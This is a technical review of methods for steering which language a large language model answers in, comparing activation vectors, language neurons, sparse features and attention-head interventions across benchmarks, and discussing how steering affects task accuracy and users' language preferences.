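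| Method | Llama 3.1: right language | Llama 3.1: relevance | Llama 3.1: overall | Aya Expanse: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Language neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Classifier direction | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 15.0 |
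| Sparse features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | not tested |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| PCA | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 7.1 |

Difference of means scores highest on Llama, but on Aya asking for the language beats every steering method. The steering methods also had an advantage, because the researchers tried several layers and strengths to choose a setting for each, while the two instructions had nothing to tune. The score for sparse features may be too low, because the published settings list a strength of 5, although 15 worked better in the researchers' tests.

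Llama's trouble with instructions is clearest when the target language is English. In one example, a Russian question about how to develop critical thinking was followed by "Respond in English", and Llama answered in Russian. With a difference-of-means vector and no instruction, it answered in English. Llama's language accuracy with the instruction was 3.7%, and about 3% of the questions were already in English, so the instruction almost never changed the language of the answer. Aya reached 89.1% with the same instruction, so the failure is more a problem with Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, than with prompting in general.

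The averages also hide large failures in languages with less training text. With the difference-of-means vector, Llama wrote Maltese in 8.7% of answers and Georgian in 21.3%. With an English instruction, the rates were 94.8% and 91.9%. Llama could evidently write something recognisable as Maltese, but the vector rarely made it do so. Using one layer and one strength for all 32 languages may partly explain these failures.

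Steering language neurons failed differently, because it produced the right language but poor answers. In Aya, it produced Swahili in 99.5% of answers, but relevance fell to 14.2, compared with 48.0 for an English instruction that produced Swahili almost as often. Aya's Swahili is weak in any case, and steering the neurons made the answers much worse. PCA had a similar effect on Llama in nearly every language, with about half of the answers in the right language and almost none of them useful.

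*CLaS-Bench* gives a good idea of what a head-level method would have to beat. It doesn't test any method that changes attention heads, so it provides no evidence of whether one would do better.

### Choosing a layer in advance

Operators usually find the best layer by trying many. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a way to predict it from the language vectors alone. At each layer, the researchers build one vector per language, compute how strongly every pair of vectors correlates, and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the resulting table of correlations. They then calculate

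$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad s = 1 - f$$

$f$ would be 1 if all 21 language vectors pointed the same way, and 1/21 if they were all unrelated. A high $f$ means that the languages look alike at that layer, and a high $s$ means that they are distinct. The rule is to steer where $f$ and $s$ are equal, on the idea that steering isn't specific to one language where the languages look too alike, and that the model struggles to produce good text afterwards where they are too distinct.

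To test the rule, the researchers prompted the models in one language, such as German, to translate an English sentence, and steered them towards another, such as Spanish. The rule selected layers 13 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma 2 9B, and these gave the best balance of language accuracy and translation quality. When the prompt and the steering used the same language, later layers were better in Llama and earlier ones in Gemma. Keeping a model in the user's language may therefore require steering a different layer than switching it to another language.

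These experiments steered through sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on 21 languages steered better than those trained on English alone, clearly in Gemma and by a smaller margin in Llama. LLaMA-Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama, gave almost no benefit at any layer, and its features separated the languages less well than the unprocessed stream did. *CLaS-Bench* used a different public set, but a similar weakness could explain its low score for sparse features. The experiments on training data mainly compared autoencoders with one another, so it remains unclear whether a good multilingual autoencoder beats a plain difference-of-means vector.

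The rule has held for only two models, and other work has found steering most effective at other depths. Michaelov and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors worked best in the final third of Llama 3.2 1B, while the best layer for Aya in *CLaS-Bench* was the fourth. The models, vectors and tasks all differ, so there may be no single best depth.

### Setting the strength for each input

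A fixed vector pushes every token equally hard, including tokens where the model was already going to write the target language. Michaelov and colleagues avoid this by treating steering as a problem in optimal control: find the smallest change that is certain to put the stream in the target language's region. They define the region with a linear classifier at each layer. If $w^T x$ is the classifier's score for the target language and $c$ is the score they require, the smallest sufficient change is

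$$\theta = \frac{c - w^T x}{\|w\|^2}\, w \quad \text{if } w^T x < c, \qquad \theta = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

Suppose that $\|w\|^2$ is 4 and the operator wants the classifier to output a probability of 99.99%, which requires a score of about 9.2. A token with a score of −2 then gets a push of 2.8 times $w$, a token with a score of 3 gets 1.55 times $w$, and a token with a score of 10 gets no push. The method needs paired sentences to train the classifiers, and Michaelov and colleagues used the same 997 per language as for their difference-of-means vectors. The method worked best when they applied it at all or most layers.

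The researchers gave eight models the beginning of a short story in English, Spanish, Hindi or Chinese and steered them to write the ending in another of these languages, with no instruction. An ending counted as a success only if it was in the target language, read like normal text, and was closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one. Optimal control did better than difference of means on five models and worse on two, with no clear difference on the eighth. It also needed less tuning, since it used one setting to beat difference of means on those five models, while difference of means used the best layer for each model.

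The guarantee covers only the classifier's prediction, and the language information the classifier uses may not affect what the model writes. Michaelov and colleagues suspect this is why optimal control could steer EuroLLM 9B into English, and from English into Spanish, but not in the other directions they tried. The same problem may explain why steering along classifier directions worked poorly for most languages in *CLaS-Bench*, even though the classifiers identified the language more than 99% of the time from layer 14 of Llama onwards.

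Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, set the steering strength without a classifier. They gradually turn a vector in the stream towards the Chinese direction and track how quickly the output of the next few layers changes. In some regions, which they call basins, the output barely changes because those layers pull nearby vectors together. Vectors from English text lie in one basin and vectors from Chinese text in another, so a push that is too weak may leave the vector in the English basin, and one that is too strong may overshoot the Chinese basin. They choose the strength that moves each vector to the bottom of the Chinese basin, and leave the vector unchanged if it is already there.

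The test used Llama 3.1 8B and 10,000 tokens of English web text. The table shows how often the model's top prediction for the next token was Chinese. Punctuation and other neutral tokens make up the rest.

| Steering strength | Chinese | Not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on 1,000 examples | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Set for each input by basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each input | 82.4% | 3.9% |

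Tuning one fixed steering strength brought most of the improvement, and setting it separately for each input added about three points. Even the best possible strength left some failures, mainly where the model was partway through an English word. The test covers only single predictions from English to Chinese, so it doesn't measure whether a whole answer would stay in Chinese or make sense.

### Suppressing unwanted switches

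Goncharov and colleagues built their PCA method for the narrower goal of stopping a model from slipping into another language partway through an answer. At the last two layers, they measure how far a token's vector lies along the language axis, multiply that by a coefficient $s$, and add the result back along the axis. If a token lies at $p$ on the axis, steering moves it to $(1+s)p$. An $s$ of −1 removes the language component, and −5 reverses it and makes it four times as large.

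The test used 20-word excerpts from TED talks, with the first half in English and the second half translated into another language. Llama 3.2 1B then wrote a 100-token continuation of each. Without steering, an index of language mixing ranged from 0.59 to 0.81, depending on the other language. With the strongest steering, it fell to 0.11 for Spanish and to 0.03 or less for Chinese, Russian and Hindi, close to the 0.02 for continuations of purely English text.

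The low index doesn't mean the text was good. Small changes in $s$ could turn fluent mixed text into endless repetition, and repeated English words would still score well on the index. The formula may be partly to blame, since a large negative $s$ also reverses tokens that were already on the English side. Goncharov and colleagues didn't measure whether the meaning survived, and they steered only towards English. It is also debatable whether the switching was unwanted, since a text that has just moved into Spanish could reasonably continue in Spanish.

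Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, collected answers in which five models had unexpectedly switched to Chinese and tracked a sparse feature for Chinese. On average, the feature's value rose over the tokens before the switch and peaked at the switch. Subtracting the feature at the last layer, on the token just before the switch, made switches less frequent, and subtracting more of it reduced them further. Subtracting an unrelated language's feature had almost no effect.

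This suggests steering only when the feature starts to rise, which would leave most of the answer untouched. But Deng and colleagues chose where to intervene by examining answers that had already switched language. A live system would have to detect the rise as it happened, and the average doesn't show how often the feature rises without a switch following.

They preferred to train the suppression into the model with a method called SASFT, which adds a penalty during fine-tuning whenever a language's features exceed their usual level on text in other languages. In Qwen3 1.7B, stray Chinese fell from 0.81% of answers to 0.22%, and stray Korean from 0.36% to none. In Qwen3 8B, stray Chinese fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%. The original paper, *SASFT* (2025), reports that penalising several layers worked better than penalising one, and that when only one was penalised, earlier layers generally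 helped less. Unlike steering, SASFT changes the weights, so an operator can't turn it off for one request.

*Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares three ways of choosing which features to change. The features come from cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what the feed-forward blocks compute. The researchers picked features by how strongly they were active on a language, by how often they were active, or by descriptions that a language model had written for them. All three methods changed the output language in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B across seven languages, and choosing by frequency worked best overall. The advantage of using descriptions is that a person can check why the method picked a feature.

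### What selecting heads changes

Adding average outputs at chosen heads is similar to layer steering, because head outputs within a layer are summed. The operator could sum the chosen averages for a layer into one vector and add it directly to the stream at that point, with the same result. Either way, the change carries over into the queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs that the model later computes from the stream, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out. With addition, then, the choice of heads only determines which vectors are added and at which layers. A difference-of-means vector includes everything that differed between the two sets of texts, such as their topics if they weren't translations of each other. A vector built from a few language heads leaves out what the other heads and the feed-forward blocks contributed, so it may carry less unrelated content.

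Replacing or zeroing a head's output differs more from layer steering than adding a vector to that output does, because it removes the head's old language signal. A vector added to a layer leaves the old signal in place and has to outweigh it.

Chou and colleagues found a possible link between the two approaches by measuring how much each head's output pointed along the language features they had steered. In layer 29 of Gemma 2 9B, head 12 contributed far more than any other head when the text was in the feature's language, and this held for all four languages. Head 1 stood out in layer 23. Steering also worked well at layer 30, but no head stood out there, and most of the signal came from layer 29. So a layer may be easy to steer because a few heads have just written the language into the residual stream, either in that layer or the one before. But Chou and colleagues only measured these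 heads and didn't change them. The text was also already in that language, so the heads might be detecting the input language.

This evidence doesn't show whether steering heads works better than steering layers. The strongest results for replacing head outputs come from answers of a few words in a vision-language model, while *CLaS-Bench* uses answers of several sentences in text models, so their percentages can't be meaningfully compared. Layer vectors have been tested in more languages and on longer answers, and they don't require a search for heads. An operator would do best to start with a plain instruction, which was enough for Aya in most languages, and try a difference-of-means vector if the instruction doesn't work. Searching for heads makes sense if that vector changes the language but harms the content, or if the model keeps answering in the language of the prompt.

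## Accuracy on tasks in a single language

Steering can correct the language of an answer while making its content wrong. A test can detect this only if it scores each answer's language and content separately. Many published tests combine the two into one score, which can rise even when the model gets more questions wrong.

### Scoring language and content separately

Suppose an operator wants Thai answers to 100 questions, but the model often answers in English. Someone who reads both languages grades the content of every answer.

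| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in Thai | 60 | 98 |
| Right answers in Thai | 42 | 62 |
| Answers in English | 40 | 2 |
| Right answers in English | 30 | 1 |
| Right answers in either language | 72 | 63 |

Steering raised the score from 42 to 62 when only Thai answers could count as right, but task accuracy fell from 72% to 63%. If steering had changed only the language, about 72% of answers would still have been right, nearly all of them in Thai, and the score would have risen by about 30 points instead of 20.

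Steering still helps readers who know only Thai, because they can use 62 answers instead of 42. For an operator who wants to know whether steering damages the model, the relevant figure is the fall from 72 to 63.

Papers often report accuracy among the answers in the target language, which here falls from 70% (42 of 60) to 63% (62 of 98). This comparison can mislead, because the two groups contain different questions. If the unsteered model kept to Thai mainly on easy questions, the steered figure would be lower even with no damage. The numbers are related by

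$$J = L \times C$$

where $J$ is the share of all answers that are both right and in the target language, $L$ is language accuracy, and $C$ is accuracy among the answers in the target language. For the steered model, 0.98 × 0.633 gives 0.62. Any two of these numbers give the third, but they don't give task accuracy, which also needs the right answers in other languages.

### Controls

Steering could lower accuracy by disturbing the model in general rather than through anything specific to language. The control for head steering is again to steer the same number of random heads from the same layers, and the control for a steering vector is to add a random vector of the same length. If accuracy falls as much with the control as with the original steering, the language signal isn't the cause.

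The operator should choose the steering strength on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. If someone tries 50 settings and reports the best accuracy on the same questions, part of that score will be due to luck.

A paired test compares the two models question by question. In the Thai example, the net loss of nine could come from 10 questions that went from right to wrong and 1 that went from wrong to right. If steering had no effect on accuracy, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The same net loss could also come from 30 questions that went from right to wrong and 21 that went the other way, which would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Both cases give the same two accuracy figures, so telling them apart requires the results for each question.

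Finally, the comparison should include a model that gets only an instruction to answer in Thai. Prompting is the easiest alternative to steering, and it roughly shows how much accuracy the model loses just by working in Thai. None of the experiments below has all of these controls.

### ReCoVeR and LSI on question answering

Sterz and colleagues designed their method, ReCoVeR, to change the language without lowering task accuracy. At each layer they average the residual stream over all tokens of the same translated sentences, which gives one vector $v_l$ for each language $l$. They then average these vectors over all languages to get a content vector $c$, and subtract it:

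$$r_l = v_l - c$$

The sentences mean the same thing in every language, so $c$ should contain mostly their shared content, and $r_l$ what is particular to the language. To keep a model in the language of the prompt, they add $r_l$, scaled to length α, to the stream. To move the model from one language to another, they add a vector of the same length in the direction of $r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{source}}$. The content vector $c$ cancels out of this difference, leaving $v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{source}}$, an ordinary difference of means. Subtracting $c$ therefore matters only when the prompt and the answer are in the same language.

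ReCoVeR changes every layer, and every token except the first. It can also restore the length of the stream vector after each change:

$$\hat{h} \leftarrow \hat{h}\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|\hat{h}\|}$$

Here $h$ is the original vector and $\hat{h}$ is the steered one. If steering turns (3, 4), which has length 5, into (8, 6), which has length 10, this step scales it back to (4, 3). The result keeps the steered vector's direction but has the original's length, so the next layer receives a vector of the usual size. Sterz and colleagues thought this might keep the model from breaking down. They used 600 translated prompts from outside the benchmarks to choose α and to decide whether to restore the length. Restoring it worked better in five of the six settings, all except Gemma 2 when it had to switch languages.

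On MMLU questions in five languages, ReCoVeR barely changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. The largest fall was in Spanish, from 55.3% to 54.9%, and the largest rise was in Swahili, from 38.3% to 38.6%. This is good evidence that the vector didn't disturb the model's knowledge. But the model had to output only the letter of the right option, so the test doesn't show what happens when it has to write out an answer.

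MultiQ requires written answers and counts an answer as right only if it is also in the expected language. The table shows the results when questions and answers were in the same language. LSI (language steering at inference) is an earlier method.

| Model | Unsteered | LSI | ReCoVeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4 | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.8 | 51.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.5 | 34.8 | 38.3 |

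LSI lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.6 points, even though it raised the share of lines in the right language by 1 to 2 points in each model, so the content of the answers must have become worse. LSI uses a classifier to find the numbers in the stream that best identify the language, and changes only those. Sterz and colleagues suspect that this produces vectors unlike any the later layers normally receive, but they didn't test that explanation. LSI's strength may also have been too high. They had to cut it to 0.01 in Gemma 2 because the model broke down throughout the usual range of 0.2 to 1.

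ReCoVeR lowered Llama's accuracy by three points. The loss is small but may not be harmless, since the share of lines in the right language also fell slightly, from 94.5% to 93.8%. Without steering, the model already answered in the language of the question nearly every time, so there was little to improve. An operator whose model already does this would do better not to steer it.

The losses are harder to see when the unsteered model answers in the wrong language more often. In another version of MultiQ, prompts in several languages each asked for an answer in a different language. On average, ReCoVeR raised Llama's share of lines in the right language from 33.1% to 93.7%, and its share of right answers from 16.6% to 25.4%. Dividing the share of right answers by the share of lines in the right language suggests that accuracy among right-language answers fell from about 50% to 27%. This estimate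 is rough because the language score counts lines and the accuracy score counts whole answers. Part of the drop could also come from the questions Llama answered in the right language before steering being easier.

Neither problem explains the results for Swahili. The share of lines in Swahili rose from 38.6% to 72.4%, while the share of right answers in Swahili fell from 22.2% to 13.1%. Right answers in Swahili could hardly have become rarer as Swahili output increased unless steering also changed the content of the answers. Basque showed the same pattern, with right answers falling from 16.2% to 13.7%.

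A trained version, ReCoVeR+, answered 40.6% of the questions on this test correctly, with about the same language accuracy. Sterz and colleagues trained it on 4,400 translated prompts and responses, so some of the gain may come from training it to answer in another language.

### Where steering breaks the output

*Steering the Language Axis* gives one of the few results that separate language, content and format. It steered Qwen3.5 2B from English to Chinese on 200 English questions from ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The steering vector came from a principal component that separates English from Chinese sentences. A steering strength of 1 moves the residual stream by the average distance between the two languages along that component.

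| | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid final answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Instruction only | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering scored best on language accuracy but produced no usable answers. Moderate steering lost 11.5 points compared with the unsteered model, a drop that is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The difference between moderate steering and the instruction could be chance (p = 0.132), though 200 questions are too few to rule out a real gap of several points.

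Many of the losses in accuracy under moderate steering were failures of format. The model gave no valid final answer in 26 of the 200 responses, and it got 92.5% of the other 174 right. A missing answer is as bad as a wrong one for a program that reads the final letter, but it might not be for a person who reads the explanation.

The ARC-Easy test didn't include steering with a random vector, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss came from disturbing the stream in general. The researchers did use that control when they measured the language of the output. At layer 18, steering towards Chinese made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length, so the steering vector clearly controls the language.

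The same researchers steered every layer of several models at many strengths. In all 20 sweeps, strong steering eventually broke the output, typically starting about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The models repeated themselves, and in 19 sweeps they also used a narrower range of words. In the *CLaS-Bench* tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers were the fragile ones, but some of this disagreement is probably due to how each study measured steering strength. *CLaS-Bench* used vectors of a fixed length, while these researchers used multiples of the distance between languages, which can make the vectors much larger late in the model.

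Fewer steering settings work when the target language is not English. Across the sweeps of Qwen3.5 9B, 82.5% of outputs were in the target language without heavy repetition when the researchers steered from Chinese to English, compared with 6.6% when they steered from English to Chinese. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 36.5% and 13.7%. These percentages depend on which strengths the researchers tried, but steering towards English was easier in every model with a full comparison.

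Fluent output in the right language can still contain new errors. A judge model compared pairs of responses with and without steering, which weren't labeled as steered or unsteered. Of 18 responses from successful Chinese-to-English settings in Qwen3.5 2B, it rated 72% as preserving the facts and 11% as contradicting the original. Their average BERTScore was 0.924, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the facts are the same.

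In one example, a Chinese prompt mentioned Bob Dylan's 2016 Nobel Prize. The unsteered model correctly confirmed the prize, though it got another detail wrong. When steered at layer 18 with a strength of 2, the model wrote in fluent English that Dylan had never received the prize. The same setting had cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.3%, making it one of the best settings by language accuracy.

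### Steering compared with prompting

*Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt, language neurons and a single sparse feature. Its first test was translation from English into German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, with 100 sentences per language. The prompted model was told the target language, while the steered model was told only to translate into "a target language", so the steering had to determine which one. The table gives averages over the five languages, with language accuracy in per cent.

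| Model | Prompt: language | Prompt: BLEU | Neurons: language | Neurons: BLEU | Sparse feature: language | Sparse feature: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.4 | 30.9 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 95.8 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | 34.8 | 25.0 | 5.4 | 91.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8 | 30.7 | 45.0 | 11.2 | 90.6 | 14.8 |

The sparse feature produced the chosen language almost as often as the prompt did, but its BLEU score was less than half as high. Much of that loss came from extra text rather than from the translations themselves, because the steered models often translated the sentence and then kept writing. For example, after one good French translation, Llama produced a long string of the digit 2.

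Some translations were poor. In a Chinese sentence about a fighter jet that crashed onto a runway and exploded, the steered model left out the crash. Scoring only the text up to the end of the translation would separate translation errors from problems with the text that follows. The comparison also favours the sparse features, because Zwirner and colleagues tested the top three at each layer and reported the best one, using the same sentences for both steps.

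The second test used MLQA. Llama 3.1 8B was given an English passage and an English question, and had to answer in German, Spanish or Chinese. GPT-4 judged the content of 100 answers per language.

| Language | Method | In the target language | Right and in the target language | Right among target-language answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompt | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
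| German | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Zwirner and colleagues define the fourth column, "overall accuracy", as the share of all answers that are right. But for German with both methods, 84% times 71% already gives the full 60%, so that figure can't include any right answers in English. The column must therefore count English answers as wrong, as in the rise from 42 to 62 in the Thai example.

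Combining the two methods clearly gave readers more usable answers. It is less clear whether steering made the model worse at the task. Among answers in the target language, the steered model was 4 to 7 points less accurate than the prompted one, but the prompted figure for Chinese comes from 20 answers, so one more or one fewer right answer would move it by 5 points. Scoring the content of the English answers as well would have measured accuracy on the task regardless of language.

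Translation results in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) suggest that steering adds little when a prompt already works. The researchers selected neurons with LAPE and set each one to the highest average activation it had reached on any sentence in the target language. For English to French in SeaLLMs-v3 7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, a prompt that named French scored 30.5 BLEU. Raising the French neurons scored 25.0 when the prompt didn't name French and 29.1 when it did.

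When a prompt already works, steering mainly risks making the output worse. Across six models and 16 languages, raising the neurons' activations lowered BLEU in about two-thirds of cases when the prompt already named the language. Most of the changes were small, but Gemma 2 9B lost 6 points in Turkish and 4 in French. Using both the prompt and steering helped on MLQA because the prompt alone usually failed there.

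### Experiments in which steering raised scores

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, found a case where steering a model towards a language improved its answers, so steering does not always damage reasoning. They gave models six worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. At one layer, they added the average difference between the model's activations for that language and for English to the residual stream. Adding it only to the tokens of the English examples worked best on average. The idea is that this makes the model's internal representations of the examples more like those of the question.

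On the MGSM maths problems, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B over 12 languages from 61.0% to 65.9%. Swahili rose from 56.0% to 65.5%, while Spanish fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.2%. Qwen 2.5 14B, a stronger model, improved from 81.6% to 84.2%.

The controls are unusually good. Kirtane and Huang used a separate set of questions for each of three steps: building the vectors, choosing the settings and measuring accuracy. They also ran the same search for settings with random vectors of the same length, which reached 62.4%, so about 1.4 points of the 4.9-point gain may have come from the search itself or from almost any disturbance. The vector for the most distant language did no better than a random one, at 62.1%, and the vector for the closest language reached 63.6%. Over three repetitions with different examples and vectors, the average gain was 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence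 interval of 3.0 to 7.8.

This is strong evidence that a language vector can help a model use English examples, but weak evidence about whether it can make the model answer in a chosen language. The worked reasoning in the examples was always in English and only the final number was scored, so a model could do well without writing any Swahili.

Rahmanisa and colleagues tested something closer to an operator's usual task of keeping a model in the language of the question. They raised the activations of language neurons while six models answered questions about regional knowledge (Include-lite), identified what pronouns referred to (XWinograd), or chose the likelier cause or effect of an event (XCOPA). The table shows the range of average changes in accuracy across the models, in percentage points.

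| Benchmark | Neurons for the question's own language | Neurons for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| XWinograd | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
| XCOPA | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

Strengthening the language a question is already in changed accuracy little on average. Strengthening another language usually lowered accuracy, though least on the knowledge questions. An intervention that keeps a model answering in Thai without hurting accuracy may therefore still hurt it when used to switch the model into Thai.

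The main evidence that changing attention heads can raise accuracy comes from Liu and colleagues. For each language, they learned a multiplier for each of the top 2% of heads on the LAHIS ranking and left the model's weights unchanged. This required 14 to 20 multipliers per language, depending on the model. They trained the multipliers on 200 questions from XQuAD, where each question is about a passage in the same language, and tested them on 800 others. Training took about 30 seconds.

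| Model | Unchanged | Trained multipliers on random heads | Trained multipliers on LAHIS heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 55.3 | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 25.2 | 29.0 |

The gain averages about 5 points over the unchanged models and 4 over random heads, so LAHIS finds heads that matter for the task. This doesn't show that enforcing a language is harmless, because the training rewarded right answers to XQuAD questions, and the multipliers could have improved how the model finds or phrases an answer in any language.

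The English results support this reading. Mistral's accuracy in English rose from 44.9% to 60.1%, the largest gain for any language in any of the three models, although English is the language it needs least help to write. Even multipliers on random heads raised its English accuracy to 52.8%. Liu and colleagues didn't report which language the answers were in. A better test for an operator would be to choose multipliers only to control the language, then measure accuracy on a task not used to choose them. Their summarisation experiment is closer to this, but its BERTScores reflect both language and content.

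### Why accuracy falls

Excessive steering strength is the easiest cause to recognise, because the output repeats itself or stops before the final answer. It can be fixed by lowering the strength until these failures disappear, then checking whether the model still answers in the chosen language. But strength isn't always the problem. When Zwirner and colleagues made their steering 50% stronger, language accuracy rose and BLEU improved slightly, while halving the strength sharply lowered both.

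Some accuracy losses may come from steering heads that help set the language but also have other functions, such as the retrieval that retrieval-transition heads perform. Lowering the steering strength may not solve this, because it weakens the useful effect along with the unwanted one. An operator could instead remove suspect heads from the list of steered heads one at a time and check whether accuracy recovers before the model starts answering in the wrong language.

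The model may also be worse at working in the target language. Without steering, Aya-23-8B answered 76.0% of XQuAD questions correctly in English, 57.6% in Chinese and 43.9% in Greek. Mistral-7B, also unsteered, fell from 44.9% in English to 6.5% in Greek. These gaps overstate the loss of accuracy from enforcing only the output language, because the passages and questions were also in the tested language, so the models had to read it as well as answer in it.

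The ARC-Easy experiment in *Steering the Language Axis* comes closer to isolating the accuracy lost by reasoning in a forced language, because the questions stayed in English. Instructing the model to use Chinese lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and moved 70.5% of the responses into Chinese reasoning. If the whole loss came from those responses, moving every response into Chinese reasoning would lower accuracy by about 9 points. Moderate steering lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, so the steering itself would account for only 2 or 3 of them.

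The valid answers suggest that steering reduces accuracy much less. The steered model reasoned in Chinese nearly every time, and 92.5% of its valid answers were correct, about the same as the unsteered model's 92.0% on all the questions. But the 26 responses without a valid answer may have been to harder questions, which would make the 92.5% too high. The unsteered model's accuracy on the same 174 questions would help settle this.

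A reasonable estimate of the accuracy this model loses to steering is between almost nothing and 9 points. The test was a favourable one, since Qwen models train on a great deal of Chinese and the questions were easy. The loss is probably larger for Swahili or Greek, and for problems that need many steps.

Better steering can't remove this kind of loss, but letting the model reason in English and steering only the final answer might avoid it. Kirtane and Huang kept the worked reasoning in English and got good results on maths questions in 12 languages, though they didn't require the final answer to be a sentence in any of those languages. A direct test would compare steering from the first token of the reasoning with steering from the first token of the answer, at the same strength and on the same questions.

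## When steering overrides what the user wrote or asked for

Steering can produce a fluent answer in the chosen language that isn't what the user wanted. Suppose an operator steers an assistant towards French, and a user asks for a German translation of "The shop opens at nine". If the assistant writes "Le magasin ouvre à neuf heures", steering has overridden the user's request for German.

Steering can also override the evidence in the prompt. A user might paste in an old French notice saying that a museum closes at six and a newer English one saying five, and get the answer "six" because steering made the model rely on the French text. Steering can override the task too, as when a user asks whether an English sentence is grammatical and the assistant translates it into French. All of these answers are in French, so they would pass a test that measures only language accuracy.

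### The language the user wants

Steering can override the language cues in a prompt. Setting 16 language heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to their English averages, which contain nothing from the current prompt, made the model answer German, French and Chinese questions in English every time. Those questions didn't name an answer language, so it is unclear how often steering would override an explicit request for German. Some models ignore such requests even without steering, as Llama 3.1 did with "Respond in English".

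Most users who mix languages don't say which language they want the answer in. Oh and colleagues examined 335 real conversations and found that users named an answer language in only 45, many of which were translation requests. To find out what people expect when they don't name one, the researchers showed mixed-language prompts to six native speakers, three of English and three of Korean.

When only a few noun phrases were in a second language, the annotators expected an answer in the language whose grammar the text followed. When the instruction and the material were in different languages, they wanted explanations and summaries in the language of the instruction, but edits and continuations in the language of the material.

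The annotators also rated how much an answer in the wrong language would bother them. For over 92% of the prompts that mixed languages within a sentence, they said they would at least specify the language they wanted in later requests, and in the worst cases they would reject the answer and ask again.

Expectations about the response language are probably less clear in real use than in this data, because Oh and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least two annotators agreed. In a pilot, requests such as "write an essay" caused disagreement because it mattered whether the word "essay" was in English or Korean, so the researchers turned those requests into questions. The annotators needed only a basic knowledge of the second language, and fluent bilinguals might mind a language switch less.

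Even so, the benchmark shows that a fixed target language would suit these users badly. Of its 537 prompts that mix languages within a sentence, 279 call for an answer in Korean and 258 for one in English. A method that always steered answers into Korean would match the expected language 52% of the time, while the worst of the five unsteered models matched it 60.9% of the time. Steering could do better than that model only if something else chose the target language for each prompt.

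Sometimes the right answer needs two languages. A Korean speaker who asks for edits to an English draft may get a Korean line introducing the revision, followed by the revision in English. Oh and colleagues accepted such answers and checked only the language of the revision. A vector that pushes every token towards one language would work against the part that should be in the other.

### Instructions instead of steering

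Naming the answer language in the prompt worked almost every time for all five models, so the operator can leave steering off if the user has already named it. Otherwise, something has to work out the language first, and the simplest approach is to give the model a general rule. Oh and colleagues tried this with a system prompt, which is text the operator places before the conversation. Its rule for mixed sentences was to answer in the language of the grammatical frame. The table shows the percentage of answers in English for sentences with an English frame and inserted Korean phrases.

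| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 21.7 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4 | 41.5 | 16.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 57.4 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75.2 | 26.0 | 2.7 |
| EXAONE 4 32B | 52.3 | 45.7 | 48.5 |

The rule almost solved the problem for Gemini but made it much worse for Qwen. Newer models may follow such rules more reliably, but an operator would need to test the rule on the model in use.

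Asking the models to decide on a language before answering didn't help consistently either, and most did worse on mixed sentences. Over 92% of the answers were in the language the model had chosen in its reasoning, so most errors came from choosing the wrong language. Steering helps a model write in a language that has already been chosen, so it doesn't address most of these errors.

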